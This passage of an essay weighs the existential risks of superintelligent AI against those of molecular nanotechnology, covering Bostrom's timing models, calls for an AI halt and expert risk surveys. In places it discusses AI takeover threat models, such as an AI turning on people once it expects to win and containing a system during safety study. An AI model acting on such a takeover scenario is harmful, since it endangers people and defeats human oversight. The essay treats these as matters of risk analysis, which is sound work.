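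The extra transition adds another factor to the calculation. If u is the risk from uploads and s″ is the risk from the AI that follows them, the chance of survival is

(1 − n)(1 − u)(1 − s″)

With n still at 10%, the uploading route gives a better chance of survival than building AI first only if the combined risk from uploads and the later AI is below 12%. Risks of 5% from uploads and 10% from the later AI would be too high, giving a 77% chance of survival. According to the same *Superintelligence 27* summary, Bostrom thought that promoting uploads made more sense for people who were pessimistic about humans solving the AI control problem. They would also have less to lose from promoting uploads if they expected AI to arrive at about the same time anyway.

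### Time for safety work

In these calculations, nanotechnology does not directly lower the risk from AI. Any drop from s to s′ comes mainly from researchers having more time to find better ways of giving AI good goals and testing it. If their work cut the remaining risk by 5% each year, the risk would take about ten years to fall from 20% to 12%. At 1% a year, it would take about 50.

But a reason to delay AI is not necessarily a reason to want nanotechnology first, because people could use the same time without building assemblers. If AI still came first but arrived ten years later, with a risk of 12% and no other disaster in the meantime, the chance of surviving both technologies would be 0.88 × 0.99, or about 87%. The chance is only 79% if AI is built now, or if nanotechnology comes first and AI follows at the same 12% risk. In his early papers, Bostrom mostly compares the two orders,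 so he gives less attention to slowing down both technologies.

Waiting is also risky, because other disasters can happen in the meantime. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished between "state risks", which build up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, and "step risks", which come with a single change. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks". An asteroid impact is a state risk, because one might hit in any year spent waiting, while launching a superintelligence is a transition risk. Nanotechnology creates a state risk if people have dangerous replicators but no shield, since each year gives somebody another chance to release one.

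A state risk favours an early launch if a superintelligence would end it, while a transition risk favours waiting if safety work is making progress. Suppose the world faces a constant background risk of h per year and launches a superintelligence after T years, when the risk from AI has fallen to s(T). The chance of getting through both is

P(T) = e^(−hT) · (1 − s(T))

Waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe launch, 1 − s(T), by a larger percentage than the background risk takes away. Bostrom (2026) attributes a rule of this kind to a model Binder published in 2021. The table applies the rule to an initial AI risk of 20%, which safety work reduces by about 5% of its current level each year.

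| Background risk per year | Best time to wait | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 years | 17% |
| 0.5% | about 16 years | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 46 years | 2% |

The best time to wait before building a superintelligence depends heavily on the background risk, which nobody knows how to measure. Someone who expects rogue states to have replicators soon could reasonably want a superintelligence within a few years, while someone with the same view of AI who thinks that danger is remote would have reason to wait for decades.

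### If assemblers are impossible or far away

The value of n should account for the chance that dangerous replicators never arrive. If the chance that anyone could build them in the relevant period is only one in ten, a 10% risk becomes 1%, and help from a superintelligence might reduce it to 0.1%. Delay would then have to lower the risk from AI by only about 0.7 percentage points, from 20% to 19.3%, to make up for losing that help.

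In 2002, Bostrom wrote that estimating the risks would require knowing, among other things, whether superintelligence would come before advanced nanotechnology. AI has since advanced very quickly, while laboratories are still a long way from building a general-purpose assembler. Superintelligence therefore seems much more likely to come first. Bostrom wanted this order, but the slow progress in nanotechnology also weakens his case for hurrying to build superintelligence, because protection from replicators is less urgent if they are not close.

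His broader argument does not depend on nanotechnology, since a friendly superintelligence could also help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But justifying an early launch would require showing that the combined yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from all such sources is high enough, which is harder than showing that they could kill a great many people.

### Bostrom's later view on timing

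In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when launching a superintelligence would be best for people already alive, which is a different question from how to minimise existential risk. Death from old age is not an existential catastrophe, but about 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a successful superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. He compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

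His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, based on the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. An immediate launch then increases life expectancy if the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. This is much less striking than it sounds, because the model compares launching now with never launching at all. It also values a tiny chance of a very long life as highly as a certainty of a much shorter one.

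In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while safety improves. The best wait is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. Fast progress shortens the wait because the risk soon becomes low, and very slow progress can shorten it because there is little to gain by waiting. The wait is longest when the rate of progress is between these extremes.

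He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming a superintelligence, because they can then study it directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop that system quickly and then wait some months or a few years before using it fully, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If safety tests kept failing, the wait would be longer. The plan works only if the developers can contain the system while they study it and competition does not force them to cut the wait short.

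The two questions have different answers in the earlier model. A person with an average of 40 years left has a yearly risk of death of about 2.5%. If AI starts with a 20% risk that falls by 5% of its current level each year, that person does best with an immediate launch. If only existential catastrophes count and their yearly risk is 0.1%, humanity does best to wait about 46 years. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* concludes from this kind of difference that selfish people who value their own survival should accept larger gambles than would be best for humanity. It warns that safety techniques that make a launch look good enough to such people might therefore not always reduce existential risk.

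*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) neither confirms nor withdraws Bostrom's 2003 conclusion. In the forum version, he says that he had planned to analyse existential risk as well, but left it for future work that might never get done. The paper suggests one advantage of getting nanotechnology first that he did not count in 2003. He now thinks that a medical breakthrough against ageing could make it worth delaying superintelligence for much longer, since people could expect to live to see a safer one. In 2003, he had listed the elimination of ageing and disease among the uses of molecular manufacturing. If nanotechnology could do this without a superintelligence, people alive today would have less to lose by waiting, though they would still have to survive the risks of nanotechnology.

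In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for "AI accelerationism", a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The description is fair for the first part of Bostrom's plan, since under some of his models it is better to reach the dangerous system sooner than developers otherwise would, but less fair for the second part, a pause. Bostrom also says that his models do not imply particular policies by themselves.

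### Calls for a halt

In 2008, Yudkowsky hoped for early Friendly AI. According to Bostrom, he and Soares now want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, including research into better algorithms, under a treaty with no end date. They still seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced a team of exceptionally intelligent people to manage the transition. This is still a proposal about which technology should come first, but it puts human enhancement before AI and does not concern nanotechnology.

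According to Bostrom, other critics think that even a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would justify halting AI development indefinitely. These proposals fit the "great care" in his 2003 conclusion, but not the "as soon as possible". They would also be hard to carry out. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want is close to the kind of strategy Yudkowsky called impossible in 2008, because a single project that ignored it might cause a catastrophe.

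Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It might push research into secret or military projects, require oppressive enforcement, or let hardware improve so much that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A premature pause might also make people less willing to accept one later, when it would do more good. Whether 2026 is too early depends on how close developers are to a system that could become a superintelligence. If they are close, a slowdown now would come at about the right time according to Bostrom's models.

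## How experts have ranked and estimated the two risks

Bostrom attached no probabilities to his 2002 ranking. In 2008, the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, asked other people for probability estimates, and those for nanotechnology and AI came out equal. Since then, nanotechnology has almost disappeared from surveys and lists of such risks, while AI has moved to the top.

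### The 2008 survey

In July 2008 the institute held a four-day conference on global catastrophic risks. An informal questionnaire asked participants, who were mainly academics, for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reported the median answers but not the number of respondents. The table gives the six causes with the highest medians for extinction.

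| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause was 19%. Like Bostrom, they thought nanotechnology was far more dangerous as a weapon than as an accident. Bostrom had ranked nuclear war above superintelligence, but the respondents thought nuclear war was only a fifth as likely as superintelligence to cause extinction.

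AI and nanotechnology weapons have the same median estimate only in the last column, for extinction. Respondents thought the weapons two and a half times as likely as AI to kill a million people, and twice as likely to kill a billion. For AI, the medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. Ratios of medians are a rough guide, but respondents seem to have expected that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone, while about half of the nanotechnology disasters on that scale would leave survivors.

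Both subjects were fresh in participants' minds because, on the last morning, Yudkowsky had spoken about AI and Treder and Phoenix had then spoken about molecular manufacturing. The headline of *Reason* magazine's closing dispatch, *The End of Humanity*, listed nanotechnology between nuclear weapons and "God-Like Artificial Intelligences". Some participants wanted governments to refuse to fund either technology, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people got it first.

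### Nanotechnology's last separate figure

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, which promotes international cooperation on large risks, published *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. Nanotechnology and AI each had a chapter. Pamlin and Armstrong assembled existing probability estimates, mostly for the next 100 years, rather than polling anyone. They called the results placeholders that better methods should replace.

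Where they could, they gave two probabilities for each risk. One is for an "infinite impact", in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. The other is for the "infinite threshold", a lesser disaster that could start a chain of events leading to an infinite impact. Their chart appears to put nanotechnology at 0.01% for the infinite impact and 0.8% for the threshold. It gives AI a range of 0–10% for both.

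The 0.01% estimate is 500 times lower than the 5% for nanotechnology weapons in the 2008 survey, even though it also covers permanent collapse. Doubts about feasibility do not seem to explain the drop, since the full Global Challenges report gives only a "very small" chance that every route to atomically precise manufacturing would fail. The estimate is probably lower because Pamlin and Armstrong expected survivors. They thought nanotechnology would cause extinction only if a war brought down civilisation and the survivors failed to rebuild, and they pointed out that surviving factories could help them rebuild.

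They excluded grey goo from the risks of atomically precise manufacturing. They argued that people could detect and fight mass replication, though some replicators might persist where removing them would cost too much. They paid more attention to small groups making large arsenals, and to whether the technology would allow quick uranium extraction and isotope separation. Those capabilities would get round the plutonium shortage that limits the enormous nuclear arsenals Gubrud feared.

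Pamlin and Armstrong reasoned that AI was more likely to cause extinction than any lesser harm, because a very intelligent system would turn on people only if it expected to win. This is why AI has the same range, 0–10%, in both columns. The range is too wide to be much of an estimate. It runs from zero to 1,000 times the nanotechnology figure, so the report does not establish which risk is larger.

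### Umbrello and Baum's assessment

Umbrello and Baum asked a broader question in 2018, which was whether atomically precise manufacturing would do more good than harm. They wrote its total value as a sum:

V = G + ε + M + Σ + A + S + X

The terms stand for general material wealth (G), the environment (ε), military affairs (M), other surveillance (Σ), artificial intelligence (A), space travel (S) and anything else (X). Umbrello and Baum judged only whether each term was positive or negative and roughly how large it was, without putting numbers in the equation.

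They expected modest gains from wealth, since extra goods matter less to people who already have plenty. The environmental gains could be very large, because cheap solar panels and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air might largely solve climate change. Governments might give up nuclear weapons if they had cheap precision ones, but terrorists and rogue states could use the same factories to arm themselves. They could not decide whether surveillance would do more to catch such groups or to help dictators. They considered space travel a clear but less urgent benefit.

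Umbrello and Baum considered AI one of the two main harms of nanotechnology, along with violence by rogue actors. Faster computers could shorten the time an AI takes to go from below human ability to far above it, which would leave people less time to train it to behave well. They counted better surveillance of AI projects as a benefit, but still thought the overall effect was negative. They also objected to Bostrom's case for building AI first so that it can protect people from nanotechnology, because his argument assumes that nanotechnology would otherwise be harmful on balance. They thought grey goo was too unlikely to affect the total.

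They tentatively concluded that the technology would be beneficial, mainly because climate change was a well-established danger and the risk from AI was more speculative. They warned that a larger risk from AI or rogue actors could reverse this conclusion.

Two of the larger terms in Umbrello and Baum's total look different now, and both changes lower it. Ordinary factories have since made solar panels cheap enough to compete with fossil fuels in much of the world, so nanotechnology has less to add. They also expected the speed of AI's rise to depend heavily on software. Developers have found that progress takes enormous amounts of computing power, which makes faster hardware more dangerous than Umbrello and Baum thought.

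Umbrello and Baum count everyone who will ever live as part of society. If future people matter as much as that suggests, a small change in the chance of extinction could outweigh the whole climate term in the sum, so determining whether V is positive or negative requires estimating that change.

### Estimates since 2017

Most later surveys cover AI alone. In 2017, researchers who publish at two leading machine-learning conferences gave a median chance of 5% that human-level AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction. The 2008 median for AI was also 5%, though those respondents were attending a conference about catastrophes.

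In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about one in six, a personal estimate. He gave one in ten to AI that does not share human goals and one in 30 to engineered pandemics. He gave no separate estimate for nanotechnology, but included it in "other anthropogenic risks", which together get one in 50.

In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) notes that Ord's total is close to the 19% of the 2008 survey. The survey's respondents, however, rated nanotechnology weapons as great a risk as AI. In Ord's table, AI accounts for more than half of the total, and nanotechnology shares a 2% estimate with every other man-made danger that he foresaw but did not list.

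In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 and reported the next year, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about nearer events, estimated the chance that each of several causes would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. For AI, the median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, hardly narrowed the gap. The main extinction questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, engineered and natural diseases, and natural events such as asteroid impacts. Participants could account for nanotechnology only in their estimates for all causes combined, where the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

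In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published AI papers. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, between 37.8% and 51.4% of them gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something equally bad, depending on the wording of the question. One version asked about future AI advances in general, another about people's inability to control advanced systems, and a third set a limit of 100 years.

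Reference works have also given nanotechnology less space over time. Phoenix and Treder's *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008) filled 23 pages of the Oxford volume in which Yudkowsky wrote about AI. The Global Challenges Foundation gave nanotechnology six pages in 2015. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* has two pages on "mature nanotechnology", near the end, and seven on AI. *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), a collection edited by S. J. Beard and colleagues, has two chapters on AI and none on nanotechnology.

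ÓhÉigeartaigh's review has a section on AI but only one sentence on atomically precise manufacturing. In that sentence, ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions that people have raised concerns and cites a 2004 paper by Phoenix and Drexler. They argued mainly that people could do such manufacturing safely, so the paper makes only a weak case for worry.

### Why attention moved to AI

The simplest explanation is that assembler research stalled, which fits the decline in writing on the subject. Umbrello and Baum found in 2018 that most of the literature on the technology's effects was more than ten years old, so authors had largely stopped adding to it by about 2008. Work on several of Jones's challenges also seems to have ended around then. But a stall does not explain everything, because nanotechnology still had a full chapter in 2015.

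Rapid progress in AI fits the later dates better. When Pamlin and Armstrong wrote, their examples of success in AI were a computer that had won a television quiz and Google's self-driving car. Within a few years, AI systems beat the best human Go players, and by 2023 they could hold a conversation and write working programs. A list of dangers has limited space, and compilers had more and more to report about AI but very little about molecular nanotechnology.

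Progress in AI has changed the published probabilities much less than it has changed how much people write about AI. The AI medians were 5% in 2008 and 5% in 2017, the tournament's AI experts gave 3%, and the answers to Grace and colleagues suggest a median somewhere below or around 10%. These groups differ, so the figures do not form a proper trend. The published ranking changed mainly because nanotechnology's figure fell in 2015 and then disappeared. AI progress seems to have made a risk of about the same size feel closer, and to have persuaded the people who build the systems to take seriously a number that only specialists in catastrophe had offered before.

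Better arguments account for part of the shift. Freitas, Phoenix and Drexler gave good reasons to think that grey goo would not arise by accident, and later writers accepted them. The argument that an AI would have the means and a reason to kill any survivors also helps explain why people who care most about extinction would choose to work on AI. But most of that argument was in print by 2008, when survey respondents still rated the two risks as equal. Authors also mostly stopped discussing Gubrud's case about arms races, though nobody seems to have refuted it.

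The people working on the subject changed too. Umbrello and Baum write that nanotechnology researchers played down atomically precise manufacturing and pursued more modest goals, and some ethicists argued that writing about it made speculation more credible and distracted from real products. As a result, the subject no longer had the scientists who might have kept it respectable. Meanwhile, thousands of researchers entered AI, where surveys could reach them.

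Drexler himself shifted his attention from nanotechnology to AI. His 2013 book on nanotechnology, *Radical Abundance*, warned of a possible arms race. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk like those he had given at OpenAI and DeepMind, Drexler (2018) discussed the future of AI. He said that for years one could talk about nanotechnology but not about advanced AI, and that this had since reversed: "You can talk about advanced AI, but not about advanced nanotechnology."

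Drexler had long been interested in AI. He had written about thinking machines in 1986, and he recalled discussing AI safety around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky told him to write the ideas up, but he put it off for decades. His remark suggests that the topics audiences would listen to had changed, not that he had come to think nanotechnology safe or impossible. He also gave AI progress as a reason for rethinking AI safety, because people could now look at real systems instead of reasoning from an abstract model of a rational agent.

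His observations led him to doubt the usual picture of superintelligence. He argued that AI systems are products of research and development that perform tasks with limited time and resources. As AI automates more of that research, progress speeds up, and people may end up with a very wide range of superhuman services without any single machine that has its own plans. His example was a translation program with extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives that only translates text. He accepted that many useful services would be agents, and that a system released onto the internet to make as much money as possible could do serious harm.

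Drexler worried less about whether companies could align their systems with their own aims than about whether those aims were good for everyone else. He had a similar fear in 1986 about the governments that would own the machines, though the technology was different.

### How much the estimates can bear

ÓhÉigeartaigh warns that experts on unprecedented technologies have little to rely on except their own judgement. Neither danger has a track record from which to calculate a rate, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. A survey can show what a group of experts believes, but surveying more of them does not supply the missing evidence.

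The estimates depend on who is asked. In the tournament, the AI experts' median was about eight times that of the superforecasters. People who think AI is very dangerous may be more likely to study it, which would raise the experts' figure. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, which is limited evidence that they can forecast to the end of the century. There is no neutral group whose estimate could settle the disagreement. The problem is worse for nanotechnology, because the only poll was of people who attended one conference.

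Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking their results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. If nine people answered 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 8%, 10%, 20% and 50%, the median would be 5%. If four others left the question blank because they thought the technology impossible, counting them as zeros would lower the median to 1%. Leaving out blanks could have inflated the figure for either risk, but perhaps more so for nanotechnology, because by 2008 scientists had been arguing for years that assemblers could not work.

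They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to judge a danger more probable overall when a list splits it into parts. The questionnaire had two entries for nanotechnology and one for AI, which may have raised the total estimate for nanotechnology relative to AI.

The categories also overlap. The median for extinction through all wars was 4%, less than the 5% for nanotechnology weapons alone. Both can be right only if at least a fifth of the nanotechnology risk came from attacks outside war, such as terrorism. Some respondents may have believed that, but it is at least as likely that they estimated each risk separately without comparing them. The questionnaire also did not specify which category should include an attack in which an AI uses nanobots, so some respondents may have counted it twice.

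An estimate of the risk from nanotechnology also depends on how likely assemblers are to be built within the period it covers. Respondents who think this less likely than they did in 2008 would now give a lower estimate, even if they think the technology is as dangerous as ever. Pamlin and Armstrong's estimate was low because they expected the machines to arrive and people to survive them, a view that calls for different precautions.

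The later sources also confirm one another less than their number suggests. Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Drexler, Baum and ÓhÉigeartaigh all contributed to the 2015 report. Drexler commented on a draft of Umbrello and Baum's paper, and Sandberg gave them background on nanotechnology. Ord's total is close to that of the 2008 survey partly because he had worked for years alongside the people who ran it.

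Specialists who know the same literature can still disagree widely. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30, while Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged such pandemics extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Ord claimed only that his figures showed the right order of magnitude. His estimate for AI, one in ten, is five times the one in 50 he gave for nanotechnology and other risks combined. If nanotechnology makes up at least half of that combined figure, the gap between it and AI is no more than tenfold, which is within Ord's stated margin.
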